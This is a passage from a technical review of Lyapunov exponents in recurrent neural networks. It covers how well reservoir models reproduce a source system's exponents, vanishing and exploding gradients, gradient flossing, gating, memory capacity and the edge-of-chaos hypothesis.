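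Hart trained 1,000 reservoirs at each spectral radius and kept only the ten with the best power spectra, so his results describe good reconstructions rather than typical ones. The reservoirs also received every variable of the source system. A reservoir given only x would need some memory to infer y and z from past values of x, which could conflict with the need to forget quickly.

False exponents do not always change the dimension. Hart's second source, the four-variable Qi system, has exponents 3.26, 0, −4.14 and −35.12. The sum of the first three is already negative, so the dimension depends only on those three and stays at 2.79 when a false value replaces −35.12.

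An older method, which reconstructs the source's state from several successive measurements, can also produce spurious positive exponents. Pathak and colleagues found none in their reservoirs, as we should expect if the extra exponents stay close to the conditional ones, which are all negative in a reservoir that follows its input reliably. This suggests computing the conditional exponents while the data drive the reservoir, and attributing to the source only the closed-loop exponents that are clearly above the largest conditional one.

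### Missing exponents

A model can also lack exponents that the source has. Pathak and colleagues trained a 9,000-unit reservoir on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes patterns that are chaotic in both space and time, and compared its first 26 exponents with the equation's. The positive exponents matched well, but the negative ones matched only after Pathak and colleagues removed two of the equation's three zero exponents from the list.

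The researchers could explain one of the two missing zero exponents. The equation conserves the spatial average of its solution, so a single recording contains only one value of that average, and the reservoir never learns what happens when it changes. When they added a term that varied in space, which leaves the equation with only one zero exponent, the two spectra agreed with no exponents removed.

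The quality and quantity of data mattered more for the negative exponents than for the positive ones. Measurement noise of up to 20% of the signal barely changed the positive exponents but made the negative ones too negative. Estimating the negative exponents reasonably well took more than 20,000 training steps, about 400 times 1/λ1.

### What does a matching spectrum support?

If the spectra match, small errors grow at the same rates in the model and the source, and their attractors have the same Kaplan–Yorke dimension. The model can then give a realistic estimate of how far ahead the source is predictable. But its values can still be wrong. A model that outputs every Lorenz variable at twice its true value has exactly the right exponents, so one also has to compare the distributions of states.

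A model can match both the distribution and λ1 without having learned the source's rule. Park and colleagues trained a model with a small random term on Lorenz data, and it reproduced the distribution of each variable well. Its exponents were 0.84, 0.01 and −11.9 with the random term, but −0.44, −0.51 and −11.75 without it. The deterministic rule it learned was therefore stable, although the Lorenz system is chaotic without any noise.

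Hart notes that a successful closed-loop reservoir may also have unintended attractors, which you can't detect from the exponents on the intended attractor.

In most scientific uses, the equations of the recorded system are unknown, so the network's exponents cannot be compared with the true spectrum. The recording can still provide an independent estimate of λ1, along with power spectra, correlations and averages, and Pathak and colleagues recommend comparing such statistics with those of the model's long-run output. The negative exponents are harder to verify, because a reservoir can match the return map of the Lorenz attractor almost perfectly and still have a third exponent of −10.5, when the true value is about −14.6.

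## What do the exponents say about gradients and training?

Backpropagation sends error signals back through the same Jacobian products that carry changes of state forwards. Gradients therefore explode when a network learns a chaotic system and vanish in a stable network, so the exponents matter for how any recurrent network learns.

### From changes of state to error signals

Suppose that the network makes an error at step t, and let e be the gradient of that error with respect to the hidden state h_t. A small change u in an earlier state h_s becomes Tu by step t, where T = J_t J_{t−1} ⋯ J_{s+1} is the Jacobian product. It therefore changes the error by

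e · (Tu) = (Tᵀe) · u.

The left side follows the change of state forward in time. The right side shows that the gradient with respect to h_s is Tᵀe. Backpropagation through time computes this gradient by multiplying e by the transposed Jacobian of each step in turn, starting with the last step.

T and its transpose have the same singular values, and over n steps the i-th is roughly e^(λ_i n). Over 500 steps, an exponent of −0.01 shrinks an error signal to 0.7% of its size, and an exponent of −0.1 shrinks it to about 2 × 10⁻²² of its size. An exponent of 0.01 multiplies it by about 148.

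The gradient for a weight adds up contributions from all the earlier steps. When gradients vanish, the contributions from distant steps vanish, so the network can't learn that an early input mattered. The contributions from recent steps hardly shrink, so the whole gradient need not be small.

The exponents describe the growth or decay of error signals only on average over long stretches. The one-unit network that starts at 0.001 has an exponent of −1.8, yet over its first nine steps it amplifies error signals about 370-fold, just as it amplifies changes of state. The readout also matters, because e includes only changes that affect the output. In a network of two separate linear units that keep 99% and 50% of their value at each step, λ1 is −0.01, but if the output depends only on the unit that keeps 50%, an error signal shrinks to a millionth in 20 steps. Inputs also move the units to steeper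 or flatter parts of φ, so the same network can carry an error signal further through one sequence than through another.

### Why the spread of the spectrum matters

Even if λ1 is exactly zero, the other exponents determine how much detail survives in the error signal. The ratio between the strongest direction and the m-th strongest after n steps is about

exp((λ_1 − λ_m) n).

With λ1 = 0 and λ2 = −0.05, backpropagation through 100 steps scales the gradient about 148 times more along the first direction than along the second. Over 500 steps, the ratio is 7 × 10¹⁰, and almost every error at the end of the sequence produces a gradient in the same direction at the beginning. Training can still strengthen or weaken one feature of the early state, but the gradient carries practically no information about the others.

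In *Gradient Flossing* (2023), Engelken found that this formula agreed well with the singular values of actual Jacobian products, computed with 256-bit numbers to avoid rounding errors. The formula also gives the number of usable directions. If training works with ratios up to 10⁵, the directions usable over n steps are those with exponents within 11.5/n of λ1. For a network with exponents 0, −0.01, −0.02 and so on, that is 12 directions over 100 steps and three over 500.

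The usual remedy for exploding gradients is clipping, which Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) proposed in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. Clipping scales down any gradient whose norm exceeds a threshold. This prevents very large weight updates, but it shrinks every component by the same factor, so the weak components stay just as weak relative to the strong ones.

### Designs that place exponents near zero

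An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector. In a linear network, h_t = V h_{t−1} + U x_t, the Jacobian at every step is V. If V is orthogonal, all the singular values of the product of Jacobians are 1, so all the exponents are exactly zero and error signals neither grow nor shrink.

With tanh units, orthogonal recurrent weights V keep the exponents near zero only while the activity stays close to zero. The Jacobian becomes diag(φ′)V, and no slope φ′ exceeds 1, so no exponent can be positive. If every unit had a slope of 0.9, all the exponents would be ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105, and 500 steps would reduce an error signal to about 10⁻²³ of its size. Orthogonal weights are therefore a good starting point for training, but gradients can still vanish once the units begin to saturate.

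Gated networks keep a nearly linear path open inside a nonlinear network. Suppose that an LSTM's forget gate receives only a constant bias b. Its value is 1/(1 + e^(−b)), and the exponent of the cell is

−ln(1 + e^(−b)) ≈ −e^(−b) for large b.

A bias of 0 gives an exponent of −0.69, so an error signal halves at every step. A bias of 5 gives −0.0067, and about 3.5% of the signal remains after 500 steps. The exponent approaches zero exponentially as the bias grows, so a moderate bias is enough to bring it close.

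The effect also appears when the gates have recurrent connections. In the random LSTMs without input that Engelken and colleagues studied, a higher forget-gate bias moved the upper half of the spectrum towards zero, while the lower half fell to very negative values. We would expect this split from an LSTM's structure, since only half of its state variables, the cells, have a direct path from one step to the next.

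Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, explain why gates do this so reliably. Their model has an update gate for each unit, and without external input the state follows

dh_i/dt = σ(z_i) (−h_i + R_i),

where R_i is the recurrent input and σ(z_i) is the gate, between 0 and 1, which the network computes from its own activity. When the gate is closed, the unit holds its value, as an LSTM cell does when its forget gate is near 1. As the gates become more like switches, more of them are almost fully closed at any moment, and each closed gate contributes an eigenvalue near zero to the Jacobian.

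Krishnamurthy and colleagues also computed the Lyapunov spectrum, which eigenvalues at single moments do not determine, and found that the exponents gather near zero as the eigenvalues do. In the limit of perfectly switch-like gates, the network is marginally stable, with its leading eigenvalues at zero, over a range of coupling strengths, whereas an ungated random network is marginally stable only at one critical strength. Even switch-like gates do not prevent chaos if the recurrent weights are too strong.

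### Gradient flossing

Engelken's gradient flossing adjusts the exponents directly during training. It minimises

L = λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_k²,

which penalises exponents on either side of zero. For a single linear unit with a positive weight v, the loss is (ln v)², and gradient descent moves v towards 1.

For a larger network, the program estimates the k largest exponents with the QR method and then differentiates the calculation. The derivative of a QR decomposition has a known formula, so the program can calculate the gradient of each ln R_ii with respect to the weights without forming the long Jacobian product. The optimiser then updates both the recurrent and the input weights. The amount of computation increases with k, so controlling the full spectrum of a large network is computationally demanding.

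In networks of 32 tanh units, flossing brought λ1 to a target of −1, −0.5 or 0 within 100 rounds, but it did not seem to reach positive targets. It could also bring all 32 exponents close to zero. For LSTMs, Engelken used the Jacobian of the full state, including the cells. λ1 again approached zero within 100 rounds.

He then trained networks of 80 tanh units on tasks whose correct output depends only on the input d steps earlier, or on the inputs d and d/2 steps earlier, so the error signal has to travel back d steps. Before training, he flossed most of the networks' exponents for 500 rounds. For the copy task, the paper gives the number of flossed exponents as both 40 and 75.

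| Task | No flossing | Flossing before training | Flossing before and early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a number from d steps earlier | unreliable beyond d = 20 | reliable at d = 40 | – |
| Compare two bits, from d/2 and d steps earlier | at chance from d = 40 | at chance at d = 70 | above 80% correct at d = 70 |

Measurements of the gradients support this explanation. Engelken measured the gradient of the final error with respect to the network's initial state, which excludes contributions from recent steps. In the bit-comparison task with d = 70, this gradient's norm stayed below 10⁻⁶ without flossing. Each episode of flossing temporarily raised it above 10⁻², and accuracy rose above chance only after the gradient became large and stayed large. Controlling only the spectral radius of V or the single-step Jacobians did not produce the same improvement. This fits the earlier result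 that exponents depend on whether successive steps stretch the same directions.

Longer delays required more exponents near zero. But in these tasks a longer delay also means the network has to store more values, because a new input arrives at every step and the network needs each one later. So the experiments can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the amount stored.

Flossing can also reduce accuracy. When Engelken repeated it every 100 epochs throughout training, accuracy fell almost to chance after each episode, then recovered, but never reached 100%. He suggests that flossing conflicts with the task because exponents near zero favour units on the steep, nearly linear part of tanh, while comparing two bits requires some units to saturate.

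The networks that succeeded did not end up with λ1 at zero either. In a related task that combined three bits after a delay of d steps, their largest exponent was roughly −0.2 e^(−0.03d). That is −0.06 for a delay of 40 and −0.024 for a delay of 70, so an error signal shrinks to about 9% of its size over the first delay and 18% over the second. Training seems to work as long as the exponent is close enough to zero for the signal to survive the delay. All of these networks were small and the tasks artificial, so it is unclear how much flossing would help a large network on text or speech.

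### Learning signals on a cycle

A network can remember something indefinitely and still have vanishing gradients. The one-unit network with stable states at ±0.96 stores one bit for as long as it runs, but its exponent is −1.8, so an error signal shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of its original size in ten steps. In *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) looked for dynamics that preserve both the memory and the learning signal.

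A continuous attractor, such as a line of fixed points, has an exponent of zero along the line because a change in that direction neither grows nor decays. However, almost any small change in the weights destroys the line. For example, a linear unit with a weight of exactly 1 has an exponent of zero, but with a weight of 0.99 its state decays, and with 1.01 it grows without limit. The original LSTM, which had no forget gate, avoided this problem by keeping the cell's weight fixed at 1 during training.

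A stable cycle in continuous time also has a zero exponent for shifts in timing along the cycle, and the cycle persists under small changes in the weights. An error signal in the direction of these shifts varies periodically instead of vanishing or exploding. Independent oscillators contribute one zero exponent each. Each oscillator needs at least two units, so a network of N units can have at most N/2 of these exponents. If the oscillators synchronise, only one zero exponent remains.

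To test the idea, Park, Ságodi and Sokół built the initial recurrent matrix from 2 × 2 blocks, each of which rotates and scales the state of a pair of units. They chose angles and scales that make each pair oscillate with a computed exponent of zero. Training could then change every weight. In *On asymptotic learning signals in recurrent networks*, Park and Sokół describe a test in which the network had to reproduce a sequence of symbols after a delay of 2,000 steps. Networks that started with oscillators learned it reliably, but ordinary tanh networks, tanh networks with orthogonal weights, GRUs and LSTMs did not. The same was true when the networks had to classify small photographs that they read as a sequence.

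Many of the networks no longer oscillated after training. The zero exponents had helped gradient descent find a solution that did not depend on them, so a trained network's Lyapunov spectrum may not show what made training possible.

The theory assumes weak input. Regular input can make an oscillator's zero exponent negative, as in the networks that Engelken and colleagues trained with periodic pulses. Park, Ságodi and Sokół also conjecture, but have not proved, that cycles and combinations of cycles are the only robust dynamics with persistent learning signals.

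### Sensitivity to the weights

The derivative of a network's state with respect to a weight can keep growing even when no exponent is positive. A zero exponent preserves the effect of a single change in state, but a change in a weight acts again at every step, so its effects can accumulate. For example, if a new weight makes an oscillator run 0.1% faster, the oscillator is a full cycle ahead after 1,000 cycles.

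Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, show that long memory makes even strictly stable networks very sensitive to their weights. Their simplest case is a single linear unit,

h_t = v h_{t−1} + x_t, with |v| < 1,

whose exponent is ln |v|. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, then

average of h² = 1/(1 − v²), average of (dh/dv)² = (1 + v²)/(1 − v²)³.

The square roots of these averages give typical sizes:

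| v | Exponent | Typical size of h | Typical size of dh/dv | The same after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 2.3 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | 7.1 | 501 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 22 | 15,800 | 0.71 |

Each time the exponent moves ten times closer to zero, the state becomes about three times as sensitive to its inputs overall and about 30 times as sensitive to its weight v. A learning rate that suits v = 0.9 would be far too large for v = 0.999. Correlated inputs make the problem worse. Orthogonal matrices do not solve it, because they put every exponent at zero.

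The last column shows a remedy that works for independent inputs. It multiplies the input by √(1 − v²), treated as a constant in the derivative, and trains ν instead of v, where v = exp(−exp(ν)). Equal steps in ν then produce ever smaller steps in v as v approaches 1. Gated networks do something similar, because the sigmoid function in a forget gate flattens near 1. Zucchet and Orvieto gave untrained networks English sentences and found that lengthening a GRU's memory barely changed the size of its gradients.

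The high sensitivity is easier to handle when the units are separate. A diagonal network concentrates it in a few parameters, and an optimiser such as Adam can take smaller steps for those alone, whereas in a full recurrent matrix each weight affects every eigenvalue, so the sensitivity spreads over all the weights. When Zucchet and Orvieto trained linear networks to imitate another network with a long memory, most of the improvement came from dividing the recurrent matrix into small separate blocks, even though this reduced the number of weights.

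They found no good way to make the frequency of oscillating units easier to learn. Rescaling the frequency to keep its sensitivity constant made learning worse when the weights were still far from a solution. Starting from oscillators can thus preserve error signals over long delays but make the frequencies hard to learn.

### Computing all the steps at once

λ1 also affects how fast training can run on parallel hardware. In *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, Xavier Gonzalez, Leo Kozachkov and colleagues explain why a negative λ1 helps the method that guesses all the states and corrects them together. Each round of corrections replaces the network with a linear approximation and solves it in roughly log T successive operations for T steps, so the method is fast if it needs only a few rounds.

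A guess at the network's sequence of states can satisfy the network's rule almost perfectly and still be far from the true sequence. Suppose the first state is wrong by ε, but every later state follows the rule exactly. Only one step violates the rule, by ε, yet the last state is wrong by about ε e^(λ1 T), which is about 22,000ε when λ1 = 0.01 and T = 1,000.

Gonzalez and colleagues make this precise with a constant μ, which measures how steeply the total violation rises away from the solution. If the Jacobian products grow or shrink at exactly the rate λ1, then

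(e^(λ1) − 1)/(e^(λ1 T) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ min(1, e^(−λ1(T−1))).

At λ1 = −0.01, √μ stays above about 0.01 for any sequence length, but at λ1 = 0.01 it is below 0.00005 after 1,000 steps. In random networks, the number of rounds rose sharply where λ1 crossed zero. On a modern graphics processor, the parallel method was about ten times as fast as step-by-step computation for stable networks but about ten times slower for chaotic ones.

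The sign of λ1 predicts the number of rounds better than its size does. On sequences of 30,000 steps, the method needed 30,000 rounds for the Lorenz system, whose λ1 is 1.02. Two other chaotic systems both had a λ1 of 0.02, but one needed 697 rounds and the other 29,765. The method needed 2 to 14 rounds when each system drove a stable "observer", a second system that estimates the full state from partial measurements. The number of rounds also depends on how nonlinear the system is, and a linear network needs only one.

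A designer can keep λ1 negative throughout training by restricting the weights. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers did this by limiting the size of its weight matrices. But parallel computation and long-range learning partly conflict. For long sequences in a stable network, the lower bound on √μ is about |λ1| when λ1 is close to zero. Moving λ1 from −0.1 to −0.001 lets error signals travel a hundred times as far but makes the guarantee for parallel computation about a hundred times weaker.

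## Do the exponents show how much of its input a network remembers?

A recurrent network carries only its state from one step to the next, so any trace of an earlier input must be in the current state. If changes to the state die out quickly, the network should forget earlier inputs quickly. This gives a simple estimate of memory from λ1, which works for some networks and fails completely for others.

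### How long a trace lasts

Suppose that one input had been slightly different. The state would have shifted by a small amount, and k steps later the shift would be about e^(λ1 k) times its original size. If λ1 is negative and a readout can detect only shifts larger than a fraction ε of the original, it loses the trace after about

k = ln(1/ε) / |λ1|

steps. For λ1 = −0.05 and ε = 0.01, this is 92 steps. Halving |λ1| doubles the time. To get the same gain from the readout alone, we would have to make it 100 times as precise.

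The formula assumes exponential decay. If a trace fades as a power of time instead, the exponent is always zero, as *Echo State Condition at the Critical Point* (2014) points out. For example, the state of the one-unit network h_t = tanh(h_{t−1}) falls roughly as √(3/(2t)), so 1,000 steps after starting at 1 it is still 0.039. The formula gives this network an infinite memory, although the trace fades.

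### The echo state property

*The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) introduced the echo state property. A network has this property if its present state depends only on its past inputs and not on the state it started from long ago. Two copies of such a network must therefore converge if they receive the same inputs, and a negative driven exponent shows that nearby copies do.

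Jaeger proved that a tanh network has the echo state property for every input if the largest singular value of V is below 1, because each step then shrinks any difference between two states. He also proved that the property fails for zero input if the spectral radius exceeds 1. In a large random network the largest singular value is about twice the spectral radius, so the guarantee covers only coupling strengths g below 0.5. Above g = 1, whether the network has the property depends on the input, so the driven exponent becomes useful. *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent* calculates that a random network driven by a slow sine wave stays stable up to a g of about 1.6.

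A negative exponent alone does not establish the property, because copies of the network that start far apart may settle into different stable states, as in the one-unit network h_t = tanh(2 h_{t−1}).

The property also doesn't measure memory. A network with V = 0 has it for every input, and remembers nothing but the current one.

### Linear memory capacity

Jaeger also proposed the standard measure of how much a state reveals about past inputs. The network receives independent random inputs, and for each delay k we fit a linear readout that reconstructs the input x_{t−k} from the present state. In the form that Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, use, the score is

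M_k = 1 − (smallest mean squared error) / (mean square of the input).

M_k measures how well the network recalls its input from k steps earlier, from 0 for no recall to 1 for perfect recall. The memory capacity is the sum of M_k over all delays, and Jaeger proved that it cannot exceed N, the number of units. Over a long recording, independent inputs at different delays behave like perpendicular vectors, while the activities of N units span at most N dimensions. If each input vector is scaled to length 1, M_k is the squared length of the part of the k-th vector that lies in the space spanned by the activities, and these squared lengths add up to at most N.

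A single linear unit shows what the exponent controls. For h_t = v h_{t−1} + x_t with |v| < 1,

M_k = (1 − v²) v^(2k),

which sums to 1 for every v. At v = 0.5, with an exponent of −0.69, the readout recovers 75% of the variance of the current input and less than 0.1% of the variance of the input five steps earlier. At v = 0.99, with an exponent of −0.01, the forgetting-time formula gives 458 steps for ε = 0.01, but the readout never recovers more than 2% of any single input. Each trace lasts a long time, but hundreds of others lie on top of it, and a linear readout can't separate them.

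So in this unit the exponent determines how the capacity is spread over the delays, but not the total. The same is true of larger linear networks. According to *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, their total capacity equals the rank of the matrix with columns U, VU, V²U and so on. Multiplying V by 0.5 lowers every exponent by 0.69 but leaves this rank unchanged.

Many published measurements nevertheless find less than the full capacity. Guan and colleagues computed the capacity of 32-unit linear networks and also found less than the limit, by amounts that depended on the eigenvalues. Rounding error is a likely cause, since it erases the faintest traces of past inputs. Real noise has the same effect. When the state has limited precision, the exponents also affect the total capacity.

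A nonlinear readout can recover much more of the input than a linear one. Suppose a unit follows h_t = h_{t−1}/3 + x_t and every input is 1 or −1. The sign of h_t gives the latest input. Subtracting that input and multiplying by 3 gives h_{t−1}, whose sign gives the input before, and so on. Each step back triples the rounding error, so in double precision this works for about 33 inputs. The forgetting-time formula gives the same number, with an exponent of −1.1 and ε = 10⁻¹⁶. A linear readout of the same unit recovers 89% of the variance of the latest input, 10% of the one before and 1% of the one before that.

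### A shift register

A shift register is a row of N linear units. At each step the first unit takes the new input, and every other unit copies the previous value of its neighbour:

h_1(t) = x_t, h_i(t) = h_{i−1}(t−1).

The register's state is a list of the last N inputs, so all N can be read from it exactly, and its memory capacity is N, the maximum. But any change to the state moves off the end of the row within N steps, so the Jacobian product is then exactly zero and all N exponents are minus infinity.

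A change does not shrink as it moves along the row. Each step shifts it to a new direction in state space, and only the last step removes it. The memory therefore depends on the order of these directions, which the infinite-time limit does not capture. Finite-time exponents are more informative here, because the largest one is exactly zero over any run shorter than N steps.

The same mismatch occurs when the exponents are finite. Suppose we feed the last of the register's 100 units back into the first with a weight of 10⁻⁶. A change then returns to the same unit every 100 steps at a millionth of its size, so every exponent is ln(10⁻⁶)/100 ≈ −0.14. With ε = 0.01, the forgetting-time formula gives a memory of 33 steps, but the register still retains 100 inputs almost perfectly.

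Networks can learn to hold memories in a similar way. *Recurrent Network Models Of Sequence Generation And Memory* (2016) started from random networks and trained a small fraction of the connections. The units became active one after another, and these sequences held short-term memories about as well as fixed points do in earlier models. This only loosely resembles a shift register, because the sequences came from recurrent interactions combined with external input and not from a feedforward chain.

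### A stored bit

The network h_t = tanh(2 h_{t−1}) has a Lyapunov exponent of about −1.8. If forgetting means that a small perturbation shrinks to a fraction ε = 0.01 of its original size, the network should forget in less than three steps. Yet without input it stores one bit indefinitely, as the sign of its state.

The exponent describes small changes around one stable state, but the memory depends on which of two widely separated states the network is in. Park and Sokół likewise distinguish a network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes from the finite difference between two stored stimuli. A strongly negative exponent protects the bit, because small disturbances die out before they accumulate. A linear unit with a weight of 1 has an exponent of zero and can store any number, but it also adds up all the noise it receives.

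A network can combine this kind of memory with the echo state property. Suppose the input to the one-unit network is zero except for a pulse of 3 or −3 about once every 1,000 steps, at random times. Either pulse is strong enough to move the unit from any state to the one with the matching sign. Two copies that start in different states therefore converge after the first pulse, so the network has the echo state property for this input. Its exponent stays close to −1.8, yet its state always shows the sign of the last pulse, which on average arrived about 1,000 steps ago. Information about the exact size of the pulse disappears within a few steps.

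### Driven random networks

Large networks rarely have such a simple structure, and their memory is usually spread over many units. In *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2016) calculated the memory of the standard random network in continuous time, with independent white noise driving each unit. Their signal was the component of the noise that all units share equally, and they treated the rest as a disturbance. A linear readout from a small fraction of the units had to reconstruct the signal after a delay.

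Part of the memory does not depend on the coupling between units, because each unit integrates its own input and gradually leaks it away. This trace is practically gone after four time constants. At longer delays, the network retains the signal only by circulating it through the recurrent weights. Schuecker and colleagues found that this network contribution is greatest when the network is locally unstable but its varying input prevents chaos. For delays of less than five time constants, memory was better at the onset of local instability, and for longer delays it was better at the onset of chaos. In the best region, the network contributed about half of the total memory capacity.

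They explain this as a balance between two effects of coupling. Signals travel well through the network if the coupling is strong and the units respond strongly. But stronger coupling also increases the fluctuations that the network itself generates, which push the units towards saturation and hide the signal.

Their formula also shows that λ1 is not the rate at which this memory fades. With the delay s measured in time constants, the memory curve is proportional to

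e^(−2s) I_0(2g⟨φ′⟩s),

where ⟨φ′⟩ is the average slope of the units and I_0 is a modified Bessel function, which for large arguments grows almost exponentially. At long delays the curve falls roughly as e^(−2(1 − g⟨φ′⟩)s). For the noise strength in their main example, chaos begins at g = 1.48. λ1 is zero at that point, so the forgetting-time formula sets no limit. But g⟨φ′⟩ is about 0.97, and the memory curve falls to about 5% of its initial value within ten time constants.

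The two rates differ because λ1 is calculated by comparing two copies of the network that receive identical noise, and a change in any direction counts. The readout has fixed weights and no access to the noise, so it can use only the part of the response that stays the same on average, whatever else the network receives. Mato and colleagues likewise found that noise, even when correlated over time, keeps the network's own correlation time finite at the edge of chaos.

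Above the onset of chaos, the total capacity falls steeply, because a chaotic network amplifies the difference that an input makes along with every other difference, including those due to the starting state and to unrelated inputs. Someone who knew the starting state and all the other inputs exactly could still work out what the signal had been, but a fixed readout has no access to that information.

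The memory peak between local instability and chaos is specific to continuous time, because the two thresholds coincide in the corresponding discrete-time network. Schuecker and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Toyoizumi and Abbott on the discrete-time network. In that work, memory was equally good at every g below 1 if the readout observed the state without noise, much as rescaling V does not affect the capacity of a linear network. An optimum near the edge of chaos appeared only when the observations were noisy.

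### Networks with exponents set by design

These results concern random weights. To see how decay time affects a network that learns, it helps to fix the exponents and train everything else. Dubinin and Effenberger (2024), in *Fading memory as inductive bias in residual recurrent networks*, did this with weakly coupled residual networks, which follow

h_t = R h_{t−1} + γ tanh(V h_{t−1} + U x_t + b).

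R is a fixed matrix, and γ is a small constant, usually 0.01. If R is r times the identity, every Jacobian is close to r times the identity, so all the exponents are close to ln r. Training can change V, U and b, but they affect the exponents only weakly. At the start of training, the eigenvalues of γV reach about 0.006 in a network of 100 units, slightly more than the difference between r = 0.995 and r = 1. Dubinin and Effenberger report that the exponents stayed in the same range during training.

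They tried values of r from 0.91 to 1.02. In one task, the network received the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time and had to classify the digit. In another, the adding problem, it received 100 to 800 random numbers and had to add the two that a second input marked.

At r = 0.95, the formula gives a forgetting time of 90 steps for ε = 0.01, and the trace of the first pixel shrinks to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of its original size by the end of the image. At r = 0.995, about 2% remains. Learning slowed as r fell further below 1 and became unstable when r was above 1. Slightly stable networks did best overall. On the adding problem, the best r moved closer to 1 as the sequences grew longer, as expected if decay time limits what a network can learn. On the digits, however, slightly unstable networks did better. Dubinin and Effenberger attribute this to the many blank pixels, which make vanishing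 gradients a greater danger than exploding ones.

Two of their comparisons changed the network but left the exponents almost the same. In the first, R rotated each pair of units by a fixed angle at every step. All the exponents are then close to zero whatever the angle, but accuracy on the digits peaked at angles near 2π/28 and its multiples. Each image is 28 pixels wide, so each pixel comes 28 steps after the one directly above it, and a rotation that completes a full turn in 28 steps aligns the traces of the two. When the pixels came in a fixed scrambled order, the angle had little effect.

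In the second comparison, the tanh was removed from a network with mixed values of r between 0.99 and 1. The table also includes an LSTM with about the same number of trained parameters, roughly 10,000.

| | With tanh | Without tanh | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, accuracy | 98.2% | 91.2% | 93.3% |
| Scrambled digits, accuracy | 95.4% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Small photographs, accuracy | 47.2% | 29.8% | 58.1% |
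| Adding 100 numbers, error | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | failed | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Adding 800 numbers, error | 2 × 10⁻³ | failed | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

Without the tanh, traces last about as long as before, but the network failed the adding problem even with 100 numbers. The task requires picking out the marked numbers, which amounts to multiplying each number by its marker, and a linear network cannot multiply two inputs. A suitable decay time can therefore be necessary for a task but far from sufficient.

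### Storing, using and learning

Researchers use "memory" for at least four quantities: the time a small change takes to decay, the information that some readout could recover from the state, the information that the network's own output uses, and the longest dependency that training can teach the network. The exponents bear directly on the first.

A probe measures the information it can recover from a network's state. *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) ran several kinds of untrained recurrent unit on short tasks, kept them running for up to 500 more steps, and then fitted a linear readout to their states. On two of the tasks the readout failed for every kind of unit, and the paper suggests that the information was not in the states. A linear probe can't establish that, because it can miss information that is there. For example, the unit with a weight of 1/3 holds about 33 past inputs, but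 a linear readout recovers little beyond the latest one.

The amount of recoverable information also depends on the size of the state. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested trained networks on the N-back task, in which they judged whether the current item matched the one N steps earlier. The score d′ measures how well a network separates matches from non-matches, with zero meaning chance. An LSTM with a 512-dimensional state scored at least 7.9 for every N, but with 32 dimensions its score fell from 8.2 to 1.8 as N grew. A linear recurrent network's score hardly fell even with 32 dimensions. A selective state-space model still fell from 8.2 to 2.9 with 512 dimensions, so size is not the only factor. The paper links this decline to gates that depend on the content of the input.

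To find out what a trained model uses, one can remove part of its history and see whether the output changes. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, compared a language model's predictions for the next token after a whole text with its predictions after only the part from position t onwards. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, is

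½ Σ_w |q(w | whole text) − q(w | text from t onwards)|,

where q is the predicted probability and the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. It is 0 if the text before t has no effect and at most 1.

They applied it to Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, after training on passages of 2,048 tokens. At the end of texts four times as long, the predictions of the 1.3-billion-parameter version still depended strongly on the very first tokens. Stable layers can have such a long reach, since an exponent of −0.0001 leaves 44% of a trace after 8,192 steps. But models with this pattern predicted worse beyond their training length, because they reached states that had not occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu then trained the models for another 500 steps, starting each passage from the final state of a different one. Distant text then affected the output much less, and the models worked on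 texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The measure does not show what the models had remembered, because removing the early text also shortens the time the state has had to develop from zero.

The training objective also affects what a model stores and uses. *MemJev* (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to direct an action policy from video frames. The model succeeded in 57.3% of test episodes with a recurrent memory and in 38.2% when it saw only the last eight frames. Leaving out the training questions about earlier events lowered the success rate by 9.7 percentage points with the memory and by 4.7 without it.

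Guan and colleagues explain why long dependencies are hard to learn if a network's memory is short when training starts. In a linear state-space layer with fixed recurrent weights, they show that the memory function M_k determines how strongly an input from k steps ago affects the gradient. If M_k is zero at the delay that matters, the gradient contains no information about the correct answer. They therefore recommend starting with the longest possible memory, even if this makes each input harder to recover accurately. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with long sequences, networks with fixed recurrent weights learned faster than fully trained ones and were about as accurate or more accurate. The exponents of a linear layer depend only on its recurrent weights, so in these networks they stayed the same while performance improved.

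Even when a gradient survives over a delay, training may not be able to use it. Munigety (2026), in *Between Amnesia and Chaos*, trained networks of 20 damped oscillators to recall a single bit after a delay. The damping γ makes error signals decay at a rate of γ/2, so they shrink to a fraction ε of their original size after a delay of (2/γ) ln(1/ε), which is the forgetting-time formula again. With ε = 0.05 and the lowest damping that kept the network out of chaos, this limit is about 50. But training the oscillators outperformed training the readout alone only for delays up to about 11. Munigety attributes the gap to the difference between a gradient large enough to detect and one large enough to learn from. Each network had only 400 training steps, so longer training might narrow the gap.

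## Do trained networks work best at the edge of chaos?

A very stable network loses the trace of an input within a few steps, and a strongly chaotic one buries it under amplified noise. This suggests that networks compute best in between, at the edge of chaos, where the largest exponent is close to zero. For trained networks, the hypothesis has three versions:

- Networks learn best if λ1 is close to zero when training starts.
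- Training moves λ1 towards zero.
- Among trained networks, those with λ1 closest to zero perform best.

Evidence for one version of the claim doesn't support the others. For instance, Park, Ságodi and Sokół initialized networks with exponents of zero. These networks learned well, but many no longer oscillated after training. And if training brought every network to the edge of chaos, λ1 could not explain why some perform better than others.

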